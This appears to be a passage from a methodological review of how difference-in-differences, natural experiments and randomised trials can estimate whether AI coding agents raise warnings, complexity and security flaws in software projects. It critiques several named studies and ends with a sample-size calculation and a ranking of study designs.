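Projects don't all adopt an agent in the same month. For years, the standard way to handle this was a two-way fixed-effects regression:

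warningsᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + β × adoptedᵢₜ + errorᵢₜ

This is the model for individual developers again, with projects in place of people and months in place of weeks. Its estimate of the agent's effect, β, can be badly wrong if the effect grows over time. Suppose an agent adds 2 warnings in its first month and 6 in its second, and nothing else changes:

| Project | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
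| Ada, adopts in month 2 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Ben, adopts in month 3 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Cy, never adopts | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The agent adds 2, 6 and 2 warnings in the three project-months when it is in use, an average of 3.3. With only Ada and Ben in the data, the regression gives β = 0. In month 2 it compares Ada with Ben and correctly finds an effect of +2. In month 3 it compares Ben with Ada, who already has an agent. Ben gains 2 warnings and Ada gains 4, so Ben's adoption appears to have removed 2 warnings. The two estimates, +2 and −2, average to 0. Adding Cy raises β to 2, still below the true average of 3.3.

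Newer estimators never use a project that has already adopted an agent as a comparison. The imputation estimator of Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess fits the project and month terms using only project-months without an agent. It then predicts what the count would have been without an agent in each of the other project-months and subtracts that prediction from the actual count. Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator compares the projects that adopted in each month with projects that have not adopted yet, then averages the results over all adoption months. Both give the correct 3.3 in this example, but they can disagree on real data.

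### Do warnings rise after adoption?

The best-known study of this kind, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026), examines Cursor. It identified 806 GitHub projects with at least 10 stars that had committed a Cursor configuration file by March 2025, and took the first such commit as the adoption date. It matched each project with up to three non-adopters that used the same main language and had similar activity over the previous six months. The text reports 1,380 comparison projects, but a summary table lists 1,172, and 801 adopters rather than 806.

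The team followed the projects from January 2024 to August 2025 with SonarQube, a static analysis tool. They counted all the warnings in each codebase every month and measured its cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow. Their headline results come from the imputation estimator, but an appendix gives two alternatives:

| Outcome | Imputation | Callaway and Sant'Anna | Two-way fixed effects |
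|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | +30% | −10% (not significant) | +18% |
| Cognitive complexity | +42% | −4% (not significant) | +26% |
| Lines added per month | +29% | +54% | +83% |

All three methods show that Cursor users added more code. Most of that increase came in the first two months, but the imputation estimates for warnings and complexity stayed high afterward.

Noise is unlikely to fully explain why the two methods disagree about warnings. He et al. suggest that Callaway and Sant'Anna's method is noisy here because few projects adopted in any one month. But its standard error implies a 95% interval from −30% to +14%, which doesn't overlap with the imputation estimate's interval of +18% to +44%.

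The methods also differ in what they adjust for. The imputation model uses each project's current number of lines, which Cursor can itself increase, while the other method uses only values from before adoption. If Cursor makes codebases grow, this difference should make the imputation estimate smaller, but that estimate is the larger of the two. The discrepancy remains unexplained, and He and colleagues advise caution about the quality results.

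*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the imputation method to agents that open pull requests, such as Codex and Devin. It dated adoption from a project's first agent pull request and included only projects with at least ten. It also separated projects that already had configuration files for an AI code editor, such as Cursor, from those where none ever appeared.

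| | No AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 401 | 117 |
| Comparison projects | 606 | 73 |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |
| Lines added per month | +77% | −6% (not significant) |

According to the paper's summary, warnings rose by roughly 18% and complexity by 39% "across settings". The 39% matches the unweighted average of the two groups' figures, although one group has more than three times as many projects as the other. For projects with an earlier AI editor, the evidence on warnings is weak, with a 95% interval from −5% to +49%.

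In those same projects, complexity was already significantly higher two months before the first agent pull request, so the pull requests can't have caused that early rise. Agarwal and colleagues found a few such early differences in both warnings and complexity, which they call concerning, but not widespread enough to show a sustained difference in trends.

Matching may also have worked less well than it seems. Given a random adopter and a random non-adopter, the propensity score model would score the adopter higher 92 to 99% of the time. The model can distinguish the two groups so well because few non-adopters resembled the adopters closely enough to make good comparisons.

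### More flaws or more code?

Even if warnings did rise by 30%, the agent's code may be no worse than human code, because larger codebases usually have more warnings. In another model that held codebase size fixed, He et al. found almost no effect of Cursor on warnings (about −1%, not significant). They concluded that much of the increase came from faster codebase growth. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their headline estimate, because the model behind that estimate already adjusts for size.

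Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, show how dividing by size can give the opposite impression. They studied 74 Java projects that had adopted an agent and 77 matched projects that had not. They dated adoption by the first agent configuration file or the first commit crediting an agent, and followed each project for six months on either side. They counted architectural smells, which are structural problems such as two packages that depend on each other.

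Smells per 1,000 lines fell by 6.7% after adoption (p = 0.004) because the amount of code grew by 12.8%, not because the architecture improved. The number of smells hardly changed (+1.1%, p = 0.82). The usual checks still supported the 6.7% estimate: the trends before adoption were flat, a false adoption date three months early produced no significant effect, and an estimator designed for staggered adoption gave −6.6%. Larsen and Moghaddam warn that vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines can mislead in the same way.

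The 95% interval for the change in the number of smells runs from −8% to +11%, so some harm is still possible. The team also lost 29 of the 180 projects it had matched, many of them large ones that the analysis software couldn't process. Under the worst assumptions about these missing projects, the fall in density could be as small as 2.3%, which is not distinguishable from zero.

Larsen and Moghaddam also argue that the Cursor study shows worse code per line, because warnings rose by 30% and lines added by only 28.6%. These figures can't be compared this way because the warnings are a total for the whole codebase, while the lines are those added each month. If a project with 100,000 lines normally adds 2,000 a month, adding 28.6% more makes the codebase only 0.6% larger after one month than it would otherwise have been. The two percentages are also too uncertain to tell whether they differ.

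### A before and after with no comparison group

An interrupted time series uses data only from projects that adopted the agent. It extends their trend from before adoption and attributes any departure from that trend to whatever changed at adoption. In the opening example, if the adopters' warnings had been steady at 10 before adoption, this method would attribute all six extra warnings to the agent, even though other projects gained three without one.

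In *From Conversation to Contribution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this design on 608 projects whose developers had saved their conversations with AI coding tools in the repository. They treated the date of the first saved conversation as the adoption date and excluded that month from the before-and-after averages. Their model allowed for a jump at adoption and a different trend afterwards, and adjusted for each project's age.

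The time-series model showed no reliable change in bug fixes, in the share of commits that touched tests, or in how often automatic builds failed. A simple average would have suggested that quality fell, because the share of commits that fixed bugs rose from 9.6% before adoption to 16.9% after it. But that share rose because monthly commits fell from 19.2 to 7.7, while the average number of bug-fix commits per project fell only slightly, from 17.3 to 16.1.

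Fang and colleagues describe their results as associations, not effects of AI. Most of the projects were less than about a year old, so the trend used to estimate what would have happened without the agent is short and unstable. New projects often start with a burst of work and then slow down, with or without an agent. The lack of a clear decline in quality is therefore weak evidence that quality did not decline, and the study did not measure security.

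### From warnings to security

Most SonarQube warnings are about style and maintenance, but some concern security problems such as hard-coded secrets and weak encryption. He et al. sorted about 195,000 warnings from the Cursor projects into 20 categories. After adoption, new security warnings per project rose from 1.78 to 3.76 a month, while new warnings of all kinds rose from 132 to 244. Security warnings made up only about 1.5% of the total, so total warnings could rise by 30% whether security warnings doubled or disappeared.

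The doubling is not a difference-in-differences estimate, because it includes no comparison projects. It may also be exaggerated, because SonarQube can delete resolved warnings from older versions of a project, which would make the months before adoption look cleaner than they were. He and colleagues use these counts only as a description.

A brief search found no difference-in-differences study of coding agents with vulnerabilities, leaked secrets or security warnings as the outcome. *The Promise and Peril of AI-Assisted Programming* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is fairly close. It applies the method to internal records from a large Chinese carmaker that had adopted a Copilot-like assistant. Defect density did not fall significantly, but the defects that occurred were more severe. However, a severe defect is not necessarily exploitable, and the records are private.

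Such a study is lacking even though security can be tracked over time. Fischer, Höbenreich and Grossklags (2023) analysed security-related commits over the full history of 51,097 GitHub repositories to estimate the effects of security alerts, security updates and code scanning. Researchers could run a similar analysis of projects before and after they adopt an agent.

A security version of the Cursor study should report the number of security warnings and the number of lines of code separately, check a sample of the warnings by hand, and run the same version of the scanner on every monthly snapshot. Using published CVEs as the outcome would be riskier, because adopting an agent may also attract more people who look for flaws.

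Small counts also cause a problem with logarithms. Many projects would have no security warnings in a given month, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so researchers often add 1 to every count first. A rise from 0 to 1 then has the same weight as a rise from 9 to 19, since both double the adjusted number. In the Java study, adding 1 roughly halved the estimated fall in smell density, from 13.0% to 6.7%. A model designed for counts would avoid the problem.

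### Why did the project adopt that month?

The hardest problem is that teams choose when to adopt an agent. Suppose a team decides in June to add payments to its web shop and starts using an agent to help. Security warnings rise that month because payment code is risky, and they might have risen just as much had the team written the code by hand. The matched projects were not adding payments, so difference-in-differences attributes the whole rise to the agent.

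The usual checks would miss this. The trend before adoption would raise no concern, because warnings were flat until the payment work began in June. Testing a false adoption date in the previous year would also show no effect, because the team wasn't starting anything new then.

Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, show how much a careful study can rule out and what remains. They asked whether Claude Code leads developers to use more programming languages. They compared 2,813 developers whose first commit crediting Claude came between April and September 2025 with 2,533 who first used it between October 2025 and January 2026. Everyone in the study eventually chose the same tool, and the later group served as a comparison only until it adopted the tool.

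In the month of adoption, developers worked in 2.5 more languages than expected, compared with an earlier average of 0.9 a month. (The average is below one because it includes months with no public work.) The result passed almost every check:

- The trend was flat for a year before adoption, apart from a small rise in the last month.
- A false adoption date twelve months early gave an effect of 0.003 languages.
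- The effect was still 1.7 after they removed every commit that credited Claude.
- Adjusting for how active developers had been before adoption made no difference.

One outcome, the cumulative number of languages, did fail. Before they used Claude, early adopters were adding new languages faster than later adopters, so Quispe and Xu use this outcome only descriptively.

Quispe and Xu still don't claim that Claude Code caused the expansion. A developer who decides to build an app in Rust may install Claude Code because Rust is unfamiliar. The new language and the first Claude commit then appear together because of the decision to build the app. The small rise in activity just before adoption fits this explanation, though it could also mean that developers tried the agent before making their first credited commit. Quispe and Xu conclude that a causal claim would need an outside reason for people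 to adopt at different times, such as a regional rollout or a price change.

The same objection is probably stronger for security. The number of programming languages in use stayed higher for months, which is somewhat hard to explain by a single new project. But a single payment feature could leave extra security warnings in the codebase for years.

### Late dates and hidden users

The recorded adoption date can also be wrong. Suppose an agent adds three warnings a month, and a team uses it for three months before committing the configuration file that researchers use to date adoption. If the baseline is the average of the six months before the file appeared, half of those months already include the agent's effect. The baseline is then 1.5 warnings a month too high, and the estimated effect is 1.5 instead of 3.

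If a team uses Cursor for three months before adding the configuration file that marks adoption, any resulting rise in warnings would begin three months before the recorded date on an event-study plot. A push to add features that began before the team adopted Cursor would look the same, so the plot can't distinguish the two. He et al. left the month just before recorded adoption out of their trend test because developers may try Cursor before adding its file, but excluding one month isn't enough if the file is several months late. Cursor introduced these files only in mid-2024, so any project that used it earlier has a recorded adoption date that is too late.

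Other projects commit a Cursor file but hardly use the agent. The Cursor estimates therefore average the effect of visible adoption over heavy users and people who soon gave up. The estimated increase in warnings was larger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files made at least 80% of the commits. This is consistent with light use diluting the average effect, although such projects may also have less independent review.

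Teams that commit AI configuration files may also differ from other agent users. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) links these files to a smaller loss of quality after adoption. If careful teams are more likely to write them, a study that uses the files to identify adopters could understate the harm among other agent users.

Comparison projects may also use agents without leaving a trace. If 30% of them adopt one when the visible adopters do, and an agent adds three warnings a month to each project that adopts it, the comparison group's average rises by 0.9 warnings a month and the estimated effect falls from 3 to 2.1. Comparison projects that used an agent throughout the study bias the estimate less, because a steady effect cancels out when researchers subtract the "before" count from the "after" count.

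Larsen and Moghaddam found traces of AI tools in 8 of their original 90 comparison projects. Correcting for those would change the fall in smell density only from 6.7% to 7.4%, but the correction can't account for AI users who left no trace. In the Cursor study, nearly half of the adopters also had files that might indicate another AI tool, most often Copilot. Its estimates therefore describe the effect of adding Cursor to whatever tools people already used, rather than the effect of starting to use AI.

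### Projects with no "before"

Difference-in-differences can't be used on a project that had an agent from its first day, because there is no earlier period to compare. Of the 100 projects Khosravani and Mockus examined, many added a Copilot configuration file within six days of their first commit, while others were years old when they added one. In a separate sample, 19 of 28 projects that used OpenHands had adopted it within 30 days of being created. Khosravani and Mockus recommend excluding these early adopters or analysing them separately.

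Excluding projects with no record from before adoption can remove a large part of the data. Fang and colleagues started with 1,240 projects, but 632 had a saved AI conversation dated no later than the repository's creation on GitHub. Some of these projects may have begun earlier on a developer's own computer, but GitHub's creation date doesn't show this.

Agents are likely to matter most in the missing projects. They make a larger share of the commits in new projects, and they may choose the login system, the database and how the program stores secrets. In an older project, people have usually made those decisions before the agent arrives. An estimate from established projects could therefore be correct for them and still be of little use for judging software that agents helped build from the start.

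Researchers could compare new projects built with agents to new projects built without them, but new projects have no past to use as a baseline. The result would again depend on who chose to use an agent and what they wanted to build.

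## Which natural experiments and trials could settle the question?

When a team starts using an agent in the same week it starts building a payment page, comparing dates cannot separate the two effects. Researchers need an event that changes who can use an agent for reasons unrelated to what anyone is building. Economists call such an event a natural experiment and call the differences in access it creates exogenous variation.

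Suppose an agent's servers sometimes fail for a few hours. Developers normally use the agent for 40% of their commits, but during an outage they manage it for only 10%. The share of all commits with a flaw is 1.70% at normal times and 1.55% during outages. If the outages changed nothing else, then

effect of the agent = change in flaw rate / change in agent use = 0.15 points / 0.30 = 0.5 points

so using the agent raises the chance that a commit contains a flaw by half a percentage point. Statisticians call the outage an instrument. It works only if it changes how much people use agents, comes at times unrelated to how risky their work is, and affects flaws in no other way. Usage records can show whether agent use fell, but no data can fully confirm the rest.

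The division also magnifies errors. If developers postpone some of their riskiest work until the agent comes back, and this lowers the flaw rate by another 0.06 points, the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The estimate also covers only work for which the outage changed what people did, which excludes anyone who switched to another agent within minutes.

Earlier studies using this approach covered chatbots and completion tools, and nearly all of them measured output rather than security. They are useful here as models for study design.

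### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and lifted the block late that month. The timing had nothing to do with Italian software projects. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four workdays before the block and the four after it began. They assumed that, without the block, Italian users would have changed in the same way as users in the other three countries.

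Italy's ban on ChatGPT had no clear effect on whether Italians did any productive work on GitHub on a given day (95% interval about −4% to +9%). Among people with newer accounts, though, activity rose by about 10% for two workdays, and projects accepted more of their pull requests. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices faulty code that they struggled to correct.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared Italy with France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it ended. Losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4%, with the largest drop among novices. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to see the effects on software work. That is plausible, but the two teams also used different control countries and output measures, so study length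 may not explain the whole conflict. Length would matter even more in a security study, because some flaws appear only when later code builds on a change.

Neither team could see who had used ChatGPT. Suppose a fifth of Italian developers relied on it and half of those got round the ban. The ban would have changed the tools of only a tenth of developers, and a 20% effect on their work would show up as a 2% effect across all Italian developers. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in Italian searches for VPNs, which can disguise a user's location, and Copilot remained legal throughout. A ban on one coding agent today would leave developers with even more alternatives.

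*Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (Quispe and Grijalba, 2024) used several governments' bans on ChatGPT to study its effects, and found that access increased the number of code uploads, repositories and active developers per 100,000 people. These national totals can't link a flaw to a developer's choice of tool, and the paper left the possible harm from low-quality code to later research.

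### Copilot's missing languages

GitHub created another natural experiment when it chose which programming languages Copilot would support. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation* (Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer, 2024) matched 1,187 Python packages, which Copilot supported from the start, with the same number of R packages, which it did not. The Python packages gained 28 to 40% more commits than if they had followed the R packages' trend. The gain was 20 to 27% when the control group was the same Python packages in earlier years.

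The OpenAI model behind Copilot could write R, but GitHub left R out for business reasons. This makes it less likely that Copilot's makers chose Python because its packages were about to grow. But if some R developers received usable suggestions anyway, comparing Python with R understates the effect. The study dates Copilot's launch to October 2021, but a restricted preview began in June, so some Python developers may have had the tool during the "before" period.

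Using this design to study security would be difficult. R packages mostly analyse data, while Python also runs many websites, so a newly discovered type of web attack would raise the vulnerability count in Python and hardly change it in R. Scanners also cover the two languages unequally. Including thousands of packages would not solve these problems, because the experiment has in effect only two units, Python and R. Researchers would also need a newer restriction to exploit, since general-purpose agents can work in almost any language.

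*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) used the restricted preview as a natural experiment. Access went mainly to Microsoft and GitHub employees and to maintainers of popular projects, so the study compared 1,660 Microsoft-owned repositories in languages that the preview endorsed with 1,095 in other languages. Rework, meaning commits added to a pull request after its submission, rose by 2.4%.

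Xu and colleagues read the extra rework as a sign of lower quality, but reviewers may instead have become stricter. The team also could not observe who used Copilot, so they inferred it from a repository's owner and language. Their best-known result is a 19% fall in commits by the most active contributors. People selected for an unusually busy year tend to be less busy the next, and the published model has no separate term for how the most active contributors in the other languages changed, so some of the fall could be regression to the mean.

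### Past collaborators as an instrument

For individual projects, a developer's past collaborators can provide the outside push. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (Song, Agarwal and Wen, 2024) uses GitHub data that most researchers lack on the monthly share of each project's developers who used Copilot. Its main method compares projects that used Copilot with similar ones that didn't. A supplementary check identifies developers whose 2020 collaborators on other projects had adopted Copilot between July and September 2021. These developers were more likely to hear about the tool and try it.

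The instrument predicted Copilot use very strongly, with an F-statistic of 268, where researchers usually look for at least 10. But Song and colleagues built it partly from the time between the collaborator's adoption and the project's own adoption, so it depends on the project's decision when it should be independent of it. This can inflate the F-statistic. It also brings back the problem the instrument was meant to remove, because a project's plans may affect when it adopts Copilot.

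A cleaner version would use only the collaborators' dates. Even then, a collaborator who adopts new tools early may also pass on good habits, such as running a security scanner. Song and colleagues acknowledge that such developers may differ in other ways. Their main analysis found more reported bugs after Copilot use but no significant change in bugs per merged pull request. They did not report results for bugs using the instrument, and few bugs are vulnerabilities.

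### What could work for agents?

**Outages** are frequent, sudden and easy to date. Because they last only hours, the model, the project and the team stay the same. But developers may postpone a large feature until the next morning and spend the outage on small repairs that they would not have given to an agent anyway. To account for this, researchers could group commits by the day developers received the task, if an issue tracker records it, and count flaws in the finished work. In the opening example, they would need about 112,000 commits from outages and as many from normal times to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 1.70% to 1.55%.

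**Staged rollouts** last longer. A company that gives an agent to some teams in January and others in June can compare the two groups in the months between. The order matters more than the dates, since starting with the keenest or least sensitive teams brings back the selection problem. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) examines Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and Copilot's command-line agent in January 2026. It compares engineers who used either tool in the rollout week with engineers who never used one. Microsoft set the date, but the engineers chose whether to join, so their enthusiasm or current task could explain a later difference. Choosing the order of the teams at random would solve this with almost no extra effort.

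**Price changes** shift use among people who care about the price. A lower price also brings in new users, as Claude Code's cheaper subscription probably did in June 2025, so researchers would have to follow people who were already active. They would also need to know who faced the new price. The comparison would fail if the vendor changed the model or the usage limits at the same time.

GitHub has used an **eligibility cut-off** before, when it ranked open-source maintainers and gave free Copilot to those above a threshold. GitHub's *Inside the research* explains that a developer just above the line is nearly identical to one just below it, so comparing the two comes close to a randomised trial. Researchers could do the same if a vendor offered a free agent to projects above a certain number of stars. The comparison would fail if projects bought stars to qualify, or if the offer also included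 a security scanner. It would also describe only popular projects near the line, and the effect might be quite different for an amateur's first web shop.

All these events change who can use a tool, but many people who can use it don't. This may be one reason del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found in *AI and jobs* that natural experiments generally show smaller productivity gains than randomised trials.

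### What trials with people have found

Randomised trials assign the tool by chance, so their results don't depend on who chose to use it. Early trials had conflicting results on security. Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe that it was secure, according to the summary in Andročec's *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026). Sandoval and colleagues had students write low-level C code and found at most a small increase in security bugs. *A Few Pages of Markdown* likewise notes that some controlled studies found no significant increase.

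These results are out of date, since the assistants came from before ChatGPT and could not run or test the code. The results also may not conflict, because the tasks differed and small trials can miss large effects. With 50 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of insecure solutions from 50% to 76%, but would usually miss a rise to 60%.

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports a trial in which 44 professional developers worked both with and without Copilot. Copilot helped them write working programs, but nobody produced a fully secure one in either condition. If everyone fails, a pass-or-fail measure can't show which condition was worse. Counting separate flaws, as Jost and colleagues did in their Gemini trial, could still reveal a difference.

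### Two experiments on the agents themselves

Two experiments from 2026 tested coding agents without human participants. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked whether flaws already in a project lead agents to write similar ones, keeping each task the same and changing only the code around it.

In one part of the experiment, the agent had to build the server side of a small web application in each of 96 tasks. In some runs, the folder held no other applications. In the rest, it held up to five finished applications that the agent did not need, which were secure in some runs and vulnerable in others. The team attacked each new application and counted it as a success only if it worked and resisted every attack.

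The other part used 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed a piece of code where a memory error had once occurred and asked the agent to write the missing code. Similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the necessary safety check or lacked it. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol read the similar code both times. It copied the check when the similar code had one and omitted it otherwise.

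| Tasks | Comparison | Average change in secure, working solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | Insecure neighbours instead of none | −3.4 points |
| Web applications | Secure neighbours instead of none | +4.4 points |
| Web applications | Insecure neighbours instead of secure ones | −7.8 points |
| C and C++ | Insecure similar code instead of secure | −35.4 points |

The paper's summary gives the figures of 3.4 and 35.4 points side by side, but they come from different comparisons. The like-for-like figures are 7.8 and 35.4. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap, which is still large, to the C and C++ tasks requiring the agent to use the surrounding code. The selection of tasks probably matters too, because the team started from 1,507 known memory errors and kept only cases where they could change the security of similar code nearby. An average over 20 such cases shows that copying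 can be a serious problem, but not how often it happens in ordinary work.

The researchers controlled the surrounding code, so they can say that it caused the difference. But they had no human comparison group, and people also copy insecure code from their colleagues. If people copy it just as often, replacing them with agents would leave this source of flaws unchanged.

In his own experiment, Andročec varied the prompt. He wrote 100 specifications for web applications and gave each to Claude Code and Codex twice, once unchanged and once with an added paragraph asking for security measures such as strong password hashing and secure session cookies. He scanned the resulting 400 applications with the same set of tools.

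| Scanner findings | 200 applications without the paragraph | 200 applications with it |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 4,019 | 2,702 |
| High severity, in the application's own code | 103 | 54 |
| High severity, in outside packages | 198 | 344 |

The paragraph cut findings by 35% after adjustment for the tool, language and complexity. But it doubled the number of outside packages the applications used directly, and total high-severity findings rose by about a third. Agents often treated a security measure as a feature to build. Among comparable Node.js applications with no users or accounts, 95% of those built with the paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 45% of those built without it.

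The experiment measures the effect of adding that whole paragraph, including the extra features it prompted. Andročec notes that a neutral paragraph of equal length would help separate the effect of the security wording from the effect of a longer prompt. Most of the improvement came from fewer findings of missing security headers, cookie settings and similar details, and he did not check whether anyone could exploit the findings.

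Neither experiment can show what happens when a real project adopts an agent. Both lack a comparison group working without one, and both leave out the people who decide which tasks to delegate, reject bad code in review or repair it later. They do show that the same model can perform much better or worse on security depending on the prompt and the project, so a trial in real projects has to record both.

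### A trial in real projects

A decisive study would assign agents at random to real work and follow the resulting code. It could run as follows:

1. Maintainers list the tasks they plan to do and mark those that involve logins, payments or other sensitive code.
2. Only then does a computer decide at random which tasks, or which developers, get the agent.
3. The project's usual reviewers handle every change, and the researchers log the prompts, the agent's version and the exact model.
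4. Security auditors examine the finished work without knowing how anyone wrote it.
5. The researchers follow the code for at least a year, searching both groups' work equally hard.

Listing the tasks beforehand stops developers from saving easy ones for whichever tool they prefer. Choosing the unit to randomise is harder. If tasks are the unit, each developer works both with and without the agent, so differences in skill cancel out. But code from both groups of tasks then ends up in the same codebase. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a flaw from one task could reappear in the next, which would make the groups look more alike. Developers may also learn a technique from the agent and use it later by hand.

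Giving each developer one condition for several months reduces this learning problem and also captures any extra work that the agent makes possible. In *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2024) showed that this can work on a large scale. They randomised access to Copilot among 5,114 developers at Dell, Accenture and Microsoft and observed them for up to fourteen months. If participants share a codebase, however, randomising whole teams would be safer.

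Trials are hard to run in 2026 because many developers refuse to work without AI. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, began a productivity experiment in August 2025 and found that more developers were declining to take part for this reason. METR thinks these refusals probably made its estimate of the speed-up from AI too low. Nobody knows which way they would bias a security trial, but the results would not apply to the developers who depend on agents most.

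One solution is to let the comparison group keep completion tools and chatbots, so that the trial measures what an agent adds to them. Many developers would probably find that easier to accept, and it may also be a more realistic comparison. Another is to randomly assign developers to the current agent or a new one. This would show whether the upgrade improves security, but not whether using agents harms it.

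Some people will ignore their assignment, and they may have unusual tasks, so the main analysis should still compare everyone by assigned group. The researchers can then divide the difference in outcomes between the groups by the difference in actual use, as in the outage example.

Auditors who expect agents to write bad code may look harder for flaws in agents' code. The researchers should therefore remove trailers, commit messages and pull request descriptions, which contain most of the signs of an agent's style, and put the code into a standard format. They should also ask the auditors to guess who wrote each change. If the auditors guess right much more than half the time, they can still tell agents' changes from people's.

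The main outcome should be the number of exploitable flaws per completed task, including any in tests, outside packages or later commits needed to finish the job. The researchers have to decide beforehand which findings count, since in Andročec's results his paragraph looks helpful if they count all findings and harmful if they count only high-severity ones. They should also report flaws per *assigned* task and the share of tasks completed, because an agent may help people finish work that the other group abandons.

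### How many commits would it take?

Suppose that each task ends in one merged commit, and that 1.5% of commits contain a flaw without an agent and 2.0% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two flaw rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the 80% chance. This gives 7.84 × 0.0344 / 0.000025, or about 10,800 commits per group.

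That figure holds only if every commit is independent, but a careless developer tends to make the same mistake repeatedly. If the trial randomises developers and each supplies m commits, the sample size must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between one developer's commits. With 50 commits per developer and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so each group needs about 37,000 commits from roughly 745 developers.

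Other complications change the number too:

| Situation | Commits per group |
|---|---|
| Independent commits | 10,800 |
| 50 commits per developer, correlation 0.05, randomised by developer | 37,000 |
| The same developers' tasks split evenly between the two conditions | 10,300 |
| Independent commits, but auditors miss half of the flaws | 21,800 |
| Independent commits, but 20% of the comparison group use an agent and 10% of the agent group don't | 22,300 |
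| Independent commits, but flaw rates are ten times lower (0.15% and 0.20%) | 110,000 |

Splitting each developer's tasks between work with and without the agent reduces the total number of developers needed from 1,490 to about 410, provided that the agent affects everyone about equally and little carries over between tasks. Published CVEs are too rare to use as the trial's outcome, since even a very large trial would collect only a handful (last row).

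Auditing would be most of the work. At 15 minutes per commit, two groups of 37,000 would take about 18,500 hours, or more than nine years of full-time work for one person. It would take less time to run the same automated attacks and AI reviewers on every commit, then have people check all the reported flaws and a random sample of the commits with none. They could use the sample to estimate how many flaws the automated search missed, and whether it missed more in one group than the other.

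### Ranking the designs

The ranking below applies to claims about how agents affect security in real projects. It assumes that each study is done well, because a badly run trial can be worse than a careful natural experiment.

| Rank | Design | Strongest claim it can support | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Randomised trial in real projects, with blind audits and follow-up | This agent caused more or fewer flaws in the participants' work | Participants may be unusual, and models change |
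| 2 | Rollout in random order | Offering the agent changed the number of flaws | Teams may share code, or get the agent elsewhere |
| 3 | Eligibility cut-off | Access changed flaws for people near the line | They may differ from most users |
| 4 | Outage, ban or price change | A sudden change in access changed flaws | People may postpone work or switch tools |
| 5 | Past collaborators as an instrument | Adoption prompted by others changed flaws | Collaborators may influence security directly |
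| 6 | Difference-in-differences with voluntary adoption | Flaws rose or fell more in adopting projects than in similar ones | A new plan may have caused both the adoption and the flaws |
| 7 | Agent-credited commits against human ones | The two sets of commits contain different numbers of flaws | Task, author, size and missing credits may explain the gap |

Laboratory trials can show that an assistant caused flaws in a set task. That is a stronger causal claim than most natural experiments allow, but it doesn't establish that the same happens after months of ordinary work and review. Experiments on agents without human developers can show which prompts and environments make an agent's code less secure, and trials in real projects should vary those conditions.
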